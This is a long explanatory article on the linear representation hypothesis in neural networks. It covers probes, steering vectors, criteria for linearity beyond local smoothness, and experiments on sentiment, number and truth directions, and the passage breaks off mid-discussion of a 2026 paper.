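# Criteria for linear encoding of concepts in neural networks, beyond mere differentiability

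## Concepts as directions in a network's activations

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of numerical steps, and at each step it holds its intermediate results as a list of numbers. Researchers often find that a human concept, such as whether a text is in French or whether a film review is favourable, corresponds to a direction in which these numbers can shift. Moving them along that direction strengthens the concept, and moving them the opposite way weakens it. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks generally encode concepts like this. Much of interpretability, the field that tries to explain how trained networks arrive at their outputs, either tests the hypothesis or assumes it. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) found only five papers that used the phrase up to 2022, and 447 new ones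 in 2025.

If concepts are directions, ordinary vector arithmetic is enough to read and alter what a network has registered about an input. But calling an encoding "linear" can be trivial, because every smooth function is approximately linear over a small enough region. Distinguishing this trivial sense from the interesting one requires some vocabulary.

### Activations, probes and steering vectors

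Most of the experiments concern transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer cuts a text into tokens (words or pieces of words), assigns each token a starting vector, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stack in terms of a residual stream, a running total kept at each token position. Each layer takes a linear projection of this total as input and adds its output back in, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the starting vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. After the last layer, a matrix converts the total into a score for each possible next token.

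The vector at one layer and one position is an activation, written h. It has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. In the residual stream, one could rotate the whole space, adjust the weight matrices that read from or write to it to match, and get a model that behaves identically. No individual entry is therefore special, so it makes more sense to look for concepts in directions than in single entries.

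Three entries are enough to show how the tools work. Imagine a miniature model that produces these (invented) activations for four short reviews:

| Review | Activation h |
|---|---|
| "This movie was terrible" | (1, 1, 4) |
| "This movie was great" | (3, 1, 4) |
| the unfavourable review in French | (2, 2, 4) |
| the favourable review in French | (4, 2, 4) |

The two English reviews form a counterfactual pair, two inputs that differ only in the concept of interest. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth et al., 2023) uses this pair to illustrate its method. Subtracting one activation from the other gives (2, 0, 0), and the French pair gives the same difference. Switching from English to French adds (1, 1, 0), whether the review is positive or negative.

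Real activations are messier, so researchers usually average over many examples. The mean difference is the average activation with the concept present minus the average with it absent. Tigges and colleagues filled a template ("I thought this movie was…") with positive or negative adjectives and verbs, then subtracted the average activation for the negative versions from the average for the positive ones at each layer. The mean difference also includes anything else that differs between the two sets of examples. If every favourable review in the miniature model's data were French and every unfavourable one English, the mean difference would be (3, 1, 0), which is sentiment plus French. Well-matched counterfactual pairs protect against this by holding everything else fixed.

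A linear probe is a weight vector w whose dot product with an activation predicts whether a concept is present, or how strongly. To fit one, a researcher labels a set of activations and runs a standard method such as logistic regression. In the miniature model, w = (½, −½, 0) gives 0 for both unfavourable reviews and 1 for both favourable ones. The first coordinate alone would give 1, 3, 2 and 4, because it changes by 2 with sentiment and by 1 with language. The weight of −½ on the second coordinate cancels the effect of language.

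Researchers add a steering vector v to a model's activations while it runs to change how strongly a concept shows in the output. Tigges and colleagues prompted a model with the start of a glowing review and added negative multiples of their sentiment direction at the first layer. The continuations became more hostile as the multiples grew larger. In the miniature model, adding the steering vector (2, 0, 0) moves "terrible" exactly onto "great" in both languages.

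The probe and the steering vector point in different directions. If someone steers with the probe by adding (1, −1, 0) to the activation for "This movie was terrible", the result is (2, 0, 4). The probe now returns 1, as it should for a favourable review, but the activation has also moved one full step in the direction opposite to French, to a point where none of the four reviews lies. Either vector could be called a concept direction, meaning a vector proposed to represent a concept, and papers do not always specify which kind they use.

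The same methods have also been used on much larger models. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions. For each emotion, they averaged the residual-stream activations over its stories, subtracted the average across emotions, and removed the main directions of variation found in emotionally neutral text. They used the resulting vectors as probes on other documents and as steering vectors. The vectors varied most along an axis running roughly from negative to positive emotion, which is closely related to sentiment in film reviews.

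### What the hypothesis says

The formulation that most later work goes back to comes from Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They call a representation linear if its features correspond to directions, "feature" being the field's usual word for what is called a concept here. Each feature i has a direction Wᵢ and, on a given input, a strength xᵢ. The activation is the weighted sum

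h = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + x₃W₃ + …

Only this last step, from strengths to activation, has to be linear. The strengths are almost certainly nonlinear functions of the text, and the computation by which a network represents "not bad at all" as praise can be arbitrarily complex. The sum can also have more terms than h has entries. Elhage and colleagues call this superposition, and it works when the directions are nearly perpendicular and few features are active at once.

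As its authors point out, the definition has a weakness, because whether a representation counts as linear depends on what one takes the features to be. Lee and colleagues describe an example from a small model trained on move sequences in the board game Othello. Linear probes were only 62 to 75 per cent accurate at identifying whether a square held a black or a white piece. On the same network, linear probes for whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99 per cent accuracy at the fourth layer.

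Lee and colleagues credit Smith (2024) with distinguishing a strong version of the hypothesis, in which all the features a network uses are linear directions, from a weak version, in which some are. One solid counterexample would refute the strong version, and researchers have offered several, such as days of the week arranged in a circle. The weak version is so hard to refute that it may not count as a hypothesis. Lee and colleagues prefer each claim to specify one model, one location in it, one feature and one set of inputs.

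In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah, who co-wrote the 2022 definition, concluded that it "conflates two importantly different claims": that every feature is one-dimensional, and that features behave linearly in the mathematical sense. Olah wants to keep the second claim, which consists of two properties. Composition as addition means that the representation of two features together is the sum of their separate representations. Intensity as scaling means that a feature grows stronger as its vector lengthens without changing direction. Both properties hold in the miniature model once (1, 1, 4) is taken as the zero point. French praise sits at the sum of the French step and the praise step, and a lukewarm review would sit at (2, 1, 4), halfway between "terrible" and "great".

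A feature can have both properties and span more than one dimension. For example, a feature for the day of the week could occupy a plane, with each day on its own ray from the origin. Moving outward along Wednesday's ray would represent Wednesday more strongly, and turning to another ray would change the day. This feature would still be linear in Olah's sense.

The scaling condition does exclude features whose coordinate encodes a value. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, a 2026 paper on how correlated features share space, describes such features, including ones whose coordinate is the cosine of an angle. Doubling that coordinate gives the cosine of a different angle, or a number too large to be a cosine, rather than a stronger version of the same feature. Some formulations omit scaling. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026), for example, writes the hypothesis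 as a sum of one vector per concept, without coefficients for strength. Olah considered adding a third requirement, that a linear function can recover a feature's intensity up to some noise, but left open whether it belongs in the definition.

### Reading, changing and parallel differences

Few experiments test a definition like this directly. Most test something narrower, and Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, sort what they test into three claims. They take a concept to be any factor that one can vary in isolation, as when a sentence changes from English to French and keeps its meaning. A network might then represent it linearly in the sense that

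- a linear probe can read the concept from the activation;
- adding a steering vector changes the concept and leaves other concepts alone;
- the differences within counterfactual pairs are all parallel, so that the step from "king" to "queen" points the same way as the step from "man" to "woman", though it may be longer or shorter.

In *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?* (2023), a talk about this work, Veitch remarked that the three "do not obviously have anything to do with each other". One can hold without another. If the favourable French review in the table instead had the activation (2, 2, 6), praise would add (2, 0, 0) in English and (0, 0, 2) in French, and these steps are perpendicular. Yet the probe (½, −½, ½) would still give 2 for both unfavourable reviews and 3 for both favourable ones. Reading would work perfectly despite the complete failure of parallelism, which the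 probe's accuracy alone would not reveal.

A probe can also find information that the network's later layers never use, in which case removing that information would not change the output. Lee and colleagues treat reading a concept as a claim about the computation from the input to the activation, and changing it as a claim about the computation from the activation to the output.

An activation can be exactly a weighted sum of concept vectors and still be hard to read. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, distinguish linear representation (the activation is such a sum) from linear accessibility (a linear probe can recover each concept's strength). If at most k of m features are active at a time and any decoding method is allowed, a number of dimensions proportional to k log(m/k) is enough to recover them all. A linear decoder requires a number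 that grows roughly with the square of k. For it to work, each feature's probe must be nearly perpendicular to the vectors of all the other features. The feature vectors themselves do not have to be perpendicular to one another, as in the first version of the miniature model, where the sentiment and language steps are 45 degrees apart.

Park and colleagues prove that the three claims can be made to agree at a language model's output, given a suitable rule for measuring angles, which they call a causal inner product. The theorem holds only under certain conditions. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, conclude that the hypothesis is a family of claims, and that two of them can both be true without either supporting the other. A successful probe is evidence that a concept can be read from the activations, and using it as evidence for anything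 else requires a further argument.

### Asking for more than smoothness

Any of these tests might succeed merely because a differentiable function is approximately linear near any given point, a property called local linearity. Suppose that sentiment in some network followed a wide arc through activation space. An experimenter who compared only mildly different reviews would see a short, nearly straight piece of the arc and report a sentiment direction. The report would be accurate for those reviews but would provide almost no evidence about how the network encodes sentiment.

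So which observations would show more than that a network is smooth? Five are worth asking for.

1. A direction estimated from one set of inputs should work for the same concept in quite different contexts.
2. The concept should follow a straight line over distances as large as those between the activations that real inputs produce.
3. When two concepts change together, the activation should move by the sum of the two separate changes.
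4. The probe that reads a concept and the steering vector that changes it should agree, so that a push along the second registers on the first and shows up in the output.
5. Conclusions about angles and lengths, such as the claim that two concepts are perpendicular, should rest on an inner product chosen for a stated reason, and should survive changes of coordinates that leave the network's behaviour as it was.

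## What smoothness, high dimension and the output layer already guarantee

We can judge each of these five observations only by comparing it with what a network without special linear structure would produce. Such a network still shows a good deal of linearity. Some comes from smoothness, some from the large number of dimensions, and some from the formula that turns the last activation into next-token probabilities.

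### Smoothness at close range

Let s(h) be a concept score, meaning any smooth function of the activation h that measures how strongly a concept is present or shows in the output. For a small displacement δ, Taylor's theorem gives

s(h + δ) = s(h) + g·δ + error, with |error| ≤ ½M|δ|²

Here g is the gradient of s at h, and M bounds how fast the gradient changes nearby. The term g·δ is a linear probe with weights g. Halving δ halves this term but quarters the error bound, so the linear approximation improves closer to h. Every smooth score therefore has a linear probe at every activation. The theorem doesn't guarantee that g is the same at different activations, so whether it is in a real model has to be measured.

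The same reasoning applies to steering. Suppose the activation follows a path h(t) as a concept grows stronger. Then

h(t) = h(0) + t·v + error, with |error| ≤ ½Kt²

where v is the direction of travel at the start and K limits how sharply the path bends or changes speed. For small enough changes, v works as a steering vector whatever the path looks like further on.

A circle of radius 10 illustrates how far a curved path departs from its tangent. The path starts at (10, 0) and runs anticlockwise, so its starting tangent points along (0, 1). After a distance of 1 along the arc, the path is at (9.95, 1.00), while an equal step along the tangent ends at (10, 1), about 0.05 away. After a distance of 10, the path is at (5.4, 8.4) and the tangent step ends at (10, 10), about 4.9 away, or nearly half the length of the step. The direction of travel also changes, with the cosine of the angle between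 the starting and current tangents falling from 0.995 at a distance of 1 to 0.54 at a distance of 10. After a quarter turn, at a distance of 15.7, the two tangents are perpendicular.

Smoothness guarantees that a straight line fits well over a short enough distance, but it doesn't determine how short that distance must be. Networks built from ReLU units, which output x when x is positive and 0 otherwise, are exactly linear within each of a huge number of regions, but this doesn't determine how large the regions are.

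### A separate linear map for every input

In *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, Golden (2025) took models from six families, including Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3, and rebuilt their output for a given text by multiplying the input vectors by matrices and adding the results. At 32-bit precision, the relative error was about one part in a million.

The method works because many of the nonlinear steps in a transformer multiply a vector by a factor that depends on the vector. A simple example is the Swish function, x·sigmoid(x), where the sigmoid rises smoothly from 0 to 1. At x = 2 the sigmoid is 0.88 and Swish is 1.76. Freezing the sigmoid at 0.88 turns Swish into multiplication by a constant, which gives the right answer at x = 2, but at x = −1 the constant would have to be 0.27. Golden froze the corresponding factors in the activation functions, attention blocks and normalisation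 steps at their values for one text, and the remaining computation was linear in the input vectors.

The resulting matrices reproduce the output for that text only, and Golden had to compute new ones for every other text. The ordinary Jacobian, the matrix of first derivatives, describes the effect of small changes to the input, but these matrices do not. For Swish at x = 2, the derivative is 1.09 rather than 0.88.

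For any nonzero input vector x and any output y, the matrix yxᵀ/|x|² maps x to y, so some matrix always exists for each input. Golden's matrices are more informative because they come from the network's own weights. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", their main output directions corresponded to plausible next words such as "most". But a concept direction must be the same vector across inputs, and this construction does not constrain how the matrices for different inputs are related.

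### What many dimensions allow

A linear probe usually includes a constant b, so its output is an affine function, w·h + b. In d dimensions, this function has d + 1 adjustable numbers. Fitting it to d + 1 activations means solving d + 1 equations in d + 1 unknowns. A solution exists for any target outputs if the activations are in general position, meaning that no three lie on a line, no four lie in a plane, and so on. For example, if a model's activations have 4,096 entries, a probe can perfectly separate any labelling of 4,097 activations in general position, even if the labels are assigned by coin flips.

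With more points, some labellings become impossible. Thomas Cover worked out how many in 1965, and *Understanding the Nature of Generative AI as Threshold Logic in High-Dimensional Space* (2026) applies the count to modern networks. Of the 2ᴺ ways to give N points one of two labels, an affine probe can separate

2 × [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, d)]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. In a plane, this comes to all 8 labellings of three points, 14 of the 16 for four points, and 32 of the 64 for six. The share is always one half at N = 2(d + 1), and the drop around that point becomes steeper as d grows. In 4,096 dimensions, a probe can separate nearly every labelling of 7,500 points and almost none of 9,000.

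An encoding that lets linear decoders separate every labelling may be less orderly. *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* gives the example of three neurons that respond to four stimuli, a triangle and a circle in red and in blue. Suppose the four responses form a square, with shape along one side and colour along the other. A linear decoder trained to tell the red shapes apart then also works on the blue ones, but no linear decoder can separate the red triangle and the blue circle from the other two, because the diagonals of the square cross. If the responses form a regular tetrahedron instead, they are in general position and linear decoders can separate all 16 labellings, but a decoder trained on the red shapes is useless for the blue ones.

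Researchers guard against meaningless fits by scoring probes on examples left out of training. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) reports a typical check on 13 language models, using probes that sort activations into three classes by the state of the evidence given to the model. Accuracy ranged from 0.69 to 0.91 with the true labels and averaged 0.332 with shuffled labels, which is what guessing would give.

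Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a harder check. They gave each word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, so a probe could do well on new sentences by memorising each word's label. They call a probe selective if it scores high on the real linguistic task and low on this control task. When they compared probes for parts of speech, the linear ones were more selective than small neural networks with similar accuracy.

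These controls can show that a probe has learned more than arbitrary labels, but they cannot show that the concept varies along a straight line. A straight cut across a circle can separate any single arc from the rest. If a concept's strength increased around the circle, a linear probe for "stronger than 5" could therefore classify new examples perfectly and pass both controls, even though no single direction would strengthen the concept everywhere on the circle.

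High dimension also limits comparisons between networks. Yao and colleagues cite a 2019 result by Kornblith and others that applies when activations have at least as many entries as there are sampled inputs and are linearly independent. Some invertible matrix then maps one network's activations on those inputs to another's. Any similarity measure that ignores invertible linear changes must therefore rate all such networks as identical.

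High dimension also makes unrelated directions nearly perpendicular. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 1/64, so a right angle between two concept directions is weak evidence of anything. Two unrelated directions are very unlikely to be parallel by chance.

### Exact linearity at the output

A language model computes the probability of each possible next token y from its final activation h by the formula

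P(y) = exp(h·u_y) / Σ exp(h·u_z)

where u_y is the token's output vector and the sum runs over all tokens z. If one divides one token's probability by another's, the sum cancels. Lee and colleagues give the example

log [P("queen") / P("king")] = h·(u_queen − u_king)

The left-hand side, called the log-odds of the two tokens, is exactly linear in h over any distance. Adding a vector v to h changes the log-odds by v·(u_queen − u_king) for any h. Reading and steering are therefore both exactly linear for this pair of words. But the same is true of "queen" and "gravel", and of a network with random weights, so we can't tell from one pair of tokens how a network encodes gender.

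The formula does not determine whether u_queen − u_king is parallel to u_woman − u_man and to many other differences of the same kind. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) defines a concept as linearly encoded if such differences all lie along one ray, whatever values the other concepts take.

They then prove that this follows if the model has learned certain probabilities. Suppose that the log-odds of female against male are the same in every context that leaves gender open, such as "The ruler of a kingdom is a", and for every pair of words that differ only in gender. Then h·(u_queen − u_king) equals h·(u_woman − u_man) for each of these contexts, so the two difference vectors can differ only in directions perpendicular to every such h.

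The condition holds when concepts are statistically independent in the training data, which is a strong assumption for real text. Jiang and colleagues therefore add a second argument that gradient descent, the standard training method, gradually aligns the differences by itself on a simplified version of the training problem. Parallel differences at the output are thus evidence about what a model has learned. But on this account they come from the statistics of text and the training method, so we should expect them even in models with quite different internal workings.

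The log-odds formula guarantees nothing about earlier layers, even though each layer adds its output to the residual stream. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* points out that a vector added at one layer changes the input to all the later layers, whose nonlinear steps produce different outputs. The final activation therefore does not simply shift by the added vector. The stream is a sum of layer outputs, each with a weight of 1, but that alone does not make later activations linear in earlier ones. The activation of a network without residual connections is also a weighted sum of layer outputs, with a weight of 1 on the latest layer and 0 on the others.

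The theorems apply only to the last layer, so only experiments can establish linearity in the middle of a network, which is where they tend to find it. Lee and colleagues mention a study of six behaviours, including refusal and sycophancy, in which probing and steering worked best at the 15th of 28 layers. They list this mismatch between the theorems and the experiments as an open problem.

### Is the hypothesis trivial or untestable?

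Veitch began by asking whether the linear representation hypothesis is true, but soon gave up on that question and "started trying to understand what it even means". A critic could go further and argue that the hypothesis is trivial or untestable. It would be trivial because probes succeed when activations have thousands of entries, small pushes to the activations work because networks are smooth, and the output layer makes log-odds linear by construction. It would be untestable because a researcher can always redefine the feature when a linear test fails. In Othello, for example, linear tests gave poor results for black and white pieces, but this did not count against the hypothesis once "mine" and "yours" had worked.

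The weak version of the hypothesis says that some features are linear. Lee and colleagues note that its defenders can dismiss any counterexample as not being one of those features. Smith, who distinguished the weak version from the strong one, says in a comment on *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* that a common way to rescue the hypothesis is to define "feature" more vaguely. In the extreme case, one could define a feature as whatever a linear probe can read, which would make the hypothesis true by definition.

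Significance tests cannot establish that an encoding is linear, because they can only reject the particular alternative specified. Lee and colleagues describe tests that reject a Gaussian distribution of activations, and others that find a better match with human labels than with randomly reassigned ones. A smooth but curved encoding could pass both kinds of test.

Still, some specific claims about linearity fail, so they are not guaranteed. Lee and colleagues note that vector arithmetic on GloVe, a set of word vectors from 2014, solved 75 per cent of the analogies in one test and fewer than 30 per cent in a larger one. They also cite Merullo and others (2025), who looked for linear maps from a model's activation for a subject to its activation for a related object. Such maps exist for relations whose two sides often appear together in the training text, such as a country and its capital.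 For rarer pairings, such as a company and its chief executive, the linear maps fail. Both kinds of relation were tested in the same models, so smoothness and high dimension cannot explain the difference.

The strong version is more open to challenge, and Smith later wrote that the essay's title should have called that version wrong. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 review, describes the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

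The repair that Lee and colleagues propose is to tie each claim to one model, location, feature and distribution of inputs, so that claims can fail one at a time. Fixing the feature means specifying the correct label for each input, a way of scoring errors, and a tolerance ε. The claim can then concern either of two things:

- Formation: there is a matrix W and a vector b such that Wh + b predicts the labels with an average error of at most ε over the distribution. For a classifier scored as right or wrong, this means an accuracy of at least 1 − ε.
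- Use: the formation condition holds, and a specified intervention on h, such as adding a vector, produces the corresponding change in the output.

Garg and colleagues require the reading error to be below ε on every text in a chosen set, not just on average.

Under this definition, the claim "a linear probe at layer 10 of this model identifies the sentiment of film reviews with 95 per cent accuracy" can be false. Switching from "black and white" to "mine and yours" makes a new claim and doesn't change the fact that the old one failed. Memorising a sample no longer helps either, because the average covers the whole distribution.

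However, the definition does not exclude the trivial cases. The log-odds of any two tokens satisfy both conditions at the last layer. A concept that runs along an arc can satisfy the formation condition, as the cut across the circle shows. It can also satisfy the use condition if the distribution contains only mild variations of the concept. A claim in this form is testable, but a network that is merely smooth may still pass the test easily.

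### A flat model and a curved model

A better test compares linear encoding with an encoding that is smooth but not linear. Two toy models make the comparison exact. Each has two concepts, say sentiment with strength x₁ and formality with strength x₂.

In the flat model, each concept has a fixed vector, multiplied by its strength:

h = h₀ + x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + noise

Later layers read sentiment with a probe w for which w·W₁ = 1 and w·W₂ = 0.

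In the curved model, sentiment moves the activation along an arc of radius 10, and formality shifts the starting point on the arc:

h = h₀ + 10 cos(φ) p + 10 sin(φ) q + x₂W₂ + noise, with φ = (x₁ + x₂)/10

The vectors p and q have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other and to W₂. The term x₂W₂ keeps formality distinguishable from sentiment. Later layers read the angle φ and subtract formality's contribution.

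Ignoring noise, the models make the following predictions for the first four criteria. The curved model starts at φ = 0, and its probe and steering vector are both q, the tangent at that point. The interaction term is the combined change in two concepts minus the two separate changes.

| Criterion | Flat model | Curved model, changes of 1 | Curved model, changes of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Cosine between sentiment directions at two levels of formality | 1 | 0.995 | 0.54 |
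| 2. Distance by which the straight line misses the path | 0 | 0.05 | 4.9 |
| 3. Length of the interaction term | 0 | 0.1 | 9.2 |
| 4. Effect of a push along the steering vector | probe and output change equally | probe +1, output +1.0 | probe +10, output +7.9 |

For changes of 1, the curved model is so close to the flat one that moderate noise would hide the difference unless the experimenter averaged over many examples. For changes of 10, the difference is easy to see. It is even larger if the experimenter applies the probe and steering vector from φ = 0 a quarter turn further along the circle. There, a push along q moves the activation straight outwards from the centre. The probe registers the whole push, but the angle and the output stay the same.

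The fifth criterion can be tested by applying an arbitrary invertible linear change of coordinates. In the flat model, equal differences stay equal and the interaction term stays zero, but the angle between W₁ and W₂ can take any value strictly between 0 and 180 degrees. In the curved model, the circle becomes an ellipse. No linear change can straighten the arc, although an unrestricted nonlinear change could. Stretching the p axis twentyfold increases the miss from 0.05 to 1, so whether a path is "nearly straight" depends on how one measures length.

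A model can also meet some of the criteria and fail others. If formality did not shift the starting point, so that φ = x₁/10, the curved model would match the flat one on the first and third criteria. Sentiment would have the same effect at every level of formality, and the two concepts would add up perfectly. But sentiment would still follow an arc, which only a test over longer distances or a comparison of reading with steering would detect.

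A trained network can contain both curved and straight encodings. In *How to track your tangent space*, Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026) trained a small network with 16-entry activations to add numbers modulo 53, so that 52 + 2 gives 1, and to reproduce a list of eight numbers, most of them zero. The network encoded the numbers for the addition task on two circles and the list along straight directions.

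To separate the two, Mackey and colleagues used the tangent space at each activation. The activations lie on a manifold, a set that may be curved, and the tangent space at a point is the flat space of directions in which one can move from that point while staying on the manifold. A point on a straight ray from the origin lies in its own tangent space, because moving further out along the ray stays on the manifold. For a point on a circle centred at the origin, the tangent is perpendicular to the point's own vector. Projecting an activation onto its tangent space should therefore keep the list and erase the circles.

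In the experiment, the projection barely affected performance on the list task but reduced addition to chance. Keeping only the part perpendicular to the tangent space preserved addition and badly damaged performance on the list task. These results depend on the choice of origin and on the circles being nearly perfect. With a less regular curve, part of the curved encoding can survive the projection and be mistaken for a linear one.

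## Does one direction serve every context and input?

Suppose we take an activation in some context c and compare it with the activation that results when only the concept changes. Write h(c, 1) for the activation with the concept present and h(c, 0) for the activation without it. One direction serves every context if there is a single vector v such that

h(c, 1) − h(c, 0) = α(c)·v, with α(c) > 0 for every context c

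Jiang and colleagues apply this condition to a model's output vectors, and here it is applied to activations. The factor α(c) must be positive but can vary, so praise might move the activation further in a gushing review than in a dry one. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh, 2026) allows α to be any real number in its formal definition. Under that looser rule, a concept would still count as linear if dirtying a kitchen moved the activation in the opposite direction from dirtying a carpet, and a probe trained on carpets would then misclassify every kitchen.

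Smoothness guarantees that one direction works approximately for contexts whose activations lie close together. In the curved toy model, the sentiment direction barely changed between nearby levels of formality but changed a lot between distant ones. So a useful test should use contexts that differ about as much as those in the network's inputs in practice.

### Measuring agreement

Real difference vectors are never exactly parallel, because no two inputs differ only in the concept, so researchers measure how close to parallel they are. The simplest measure is the average cosine over all pairs of difference vectors. Another is the cosine between one difference vector and the average of the others. To test transfer between contexts, researchers average the difference vectors from one context and compare that average with the difference vectors from another.

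The average cosine between pairs of difference vectors and the cosine between each vector and their mean can be quite different for the same data. If difference vectors of length 1 have an average pairwise cosine of c, the mean of many of them has a length of about √c, and its dot product with a typical difference vector is about c. The cosine between the two is therefore about c/√c, or √c. For example, an average pairwise cosine of 0.2 corresponds to a cosine of about 0.45 with the mean, which is higher because averaging cancels what is specific to individual difference vectors.

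The cosines also need a baseline. Random directions are too weak a baseline because they are nearly perpendicular in a space this large. Activations also vary far more in some directions than in others, which can make the differences for unrelated concepts look alike. Fairer baselines are activation differences between randomly chosen inputs, or directions for other concepts. A cosine above such a baseline shows that the contexts share something, and its size indicates how much.

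Accurate linear probes in two settings do not show that one direction serves both, because the direction can change while the distinction stays readable. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) illustrates this by comparing a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, with a version that had gone through reinforcement learning. In each model, a linear probe separated reasoning problems from factual questions almost perfectly, but the two probes had an average cosine similarity of only 0.445. The experiment compares two versions of a model rather than two contexts, and a classifier that saw only the vocabulary of the questions did nearly as well.

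### Number directions in pictures

Images are a demanding test because the same concept can appear in pictures that have almost nothing else in common. Sonthalia and colleagues studied ten changes of concept in 46 vision encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a vector. For the change from two to three, they used images of handwritten digits, raised fingers, dots and computer-rendered spheres.

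A photograph of two fingers has no exact counterpart showing three, so within each set of images they matched every "two" with a "three" to minimize the total distance between partners. They computed the mean difference between partners in each set, then measured its cosine with held-out differences from the same set and with differences from the other sets. Random pairs of images were the baseline.

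Within a single set, 99.1 per cent of the tests beat the baseline. This is easy to achieve, because the held-out differences tend to point the same way as the mean whenever the encoder puts twos and threes in different places on average. Between sets, where the result is informative, 52.2 per cent did. The share was 99.3 per cent for dog to horse, 94.6 per cent for young to old, 46.9 per cent for two to three, and 18.3 per cent for dry to wet. Sonthalia and colleagues suggest that a dog keeps its shape in a photograph or a sketch, and wrinkles indicate age on a face or a hand, whereas three dots and a handwritten 3 share no visual cue.

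Directions that pass the test can agree very little or a lot. Dividing the cosine between sets by the cosine within the target set estimates the angle between the two mean directions and removes much of the noise in individual pairs. The table shows this estimate for the change from two to three, with the direction computed from dots and applied to images of spheres.

| Encoder and training | Spheres direction on held-out spheres | Dots direction on spheres | Estimated cosine between the two directions |
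|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised (labelled images) | 0.46 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| DINOv3 (images only) | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| MAE (filling in hidden patches) | 0.58 | 0.30 | 0.52 |
| CLIP (images with captions) | 0.72 | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| SigLIP (images with captions) | 0.77 | 0.54 | 0.70 |

All five encoders pass the significance test here, but the two directions are nearly the same only in SigLIP. The dots direction transfers less well to handwritten digits. Its cosine with the digit differences is 0.17 in both CLIP and SigLIP, which corresponds to about 0.26 between the directions, and in the other three encoders it does no better than the baseline. Training on captions may help because captions use the same word for three dots and three fingers, though these encoders also differ in data and size.

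Sonthalia and colleagues used the direction from one set of images to classify the images in another. Across encoders, accuracy was higher when the directions from different sets agreed more. The threshold did not transfer with the direction, so they had to find the midpoint of each new set from ten labelled images.

### Truth across topics, negation and conversation

A single truth direction in a language model would have to work for statements about cities, arithmetic and Spanish vocabulary. Marks and Tegmark (2024) found in *The Geometry of Truth* that probes trained on true and false statements about one subject often worked on others, even subjects as different as number comparisons and translation. Negation is harder because inserting "not" reverses whether a statement is true but leaves most of its words unchanged. Probes trained only on affirmative statements can fail on negated ones.

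Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) offer an explanation in *Truth is Universal*. They approximate the activation for a statement as

h = μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

where μ depends on the topic, τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. Going from false to true adds 2(t_G + t_P) to an affirmative statement and 2(t_G − t_P) to a negated one. If t_G and t_P are perpendicular and equally long, these two steps are perpendicular as well. A probe along t_G + t_P, which is what the affirmative statements alone would suggest, gives the same reading for true and false negated statements. A probe along t_G works for both kinds.

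In this case the differences are not parallel, so the criterion fails in its strict form, even though one probe can classify truth in every context. A researcher who trained a probe only on affirmative statements would conclude that the truth direction does not generalise, while training on both affirmative and negated statements would lead to the opposite conclusion.

Later tests suggest that the answer also depends on the model. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, found that not every language model has a consistent truth direction, and that more capable models had more consistent ones, especially with negation. In models with a consistent direction, probes trained on simple statements also worked on logically transformed statements and question answering.

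*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), by Lampinen, Li and colleagues, reports that claims on the factual side of a truth direction at the start of a conversation can end up on the non-factual side, and vice versa. The shift mostly affected claims related to the conversation and left generic facts where they were. Steering along the same direction also had very different effects at different points in the conversation. One reading is that the truth direction itself changed. Another is that the direction was always closer to "what the speaker would assert here", and stayed the same while the model took on a new role. To distinguish these explanations, a probe's labels would have to include what the role implies as well as real-world truth.

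### The most effective direction in each context

The most direct challenge to context invariance comes from language models' outputs. In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, Shafran and Geva (2026) asked which direction of change in an activation would most increase the probability that the next token expresses a given concept, and whether that direction is the same in every context.

Let r be a list with a 1 for every token that expresses the concept and a 0 for every other token. Let p be the model's next-token probabilities, and J the Jacobian from the activation to the token scores. A small push v changes the score of token y by (Jv)_y, and its probability by p_y times the amount by which that change exceeds the probability-weighted average change. Summing over the concept's tokens gives the covariance between r and Jv, which is a product of three factors:

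change in concept probability ≈ σ_p(Jv) × σ_p(r) × Corr_p(r, Jv)

Here σ_p is a standard deviation and Corr_p a correlation, both taken over the vocabulary with each token weighted by its probability.

Shafran and Geva call σ_p(Jv) capacity, which measures how much the push changes the tokens' scores relative to one another, regardless of which scores rise. They call σ_p(r) responsiveness. If the concept's tokens have a total probability of P, responsiveness equals √(P(1 − P)), which is 0.5 when P is one half and about 0.1 when P is 1 per cent. The correlation, which they call alignment, indicates whether the scores rise for the concept's tokens or for others. If it is negative, the push suppresses the concept.

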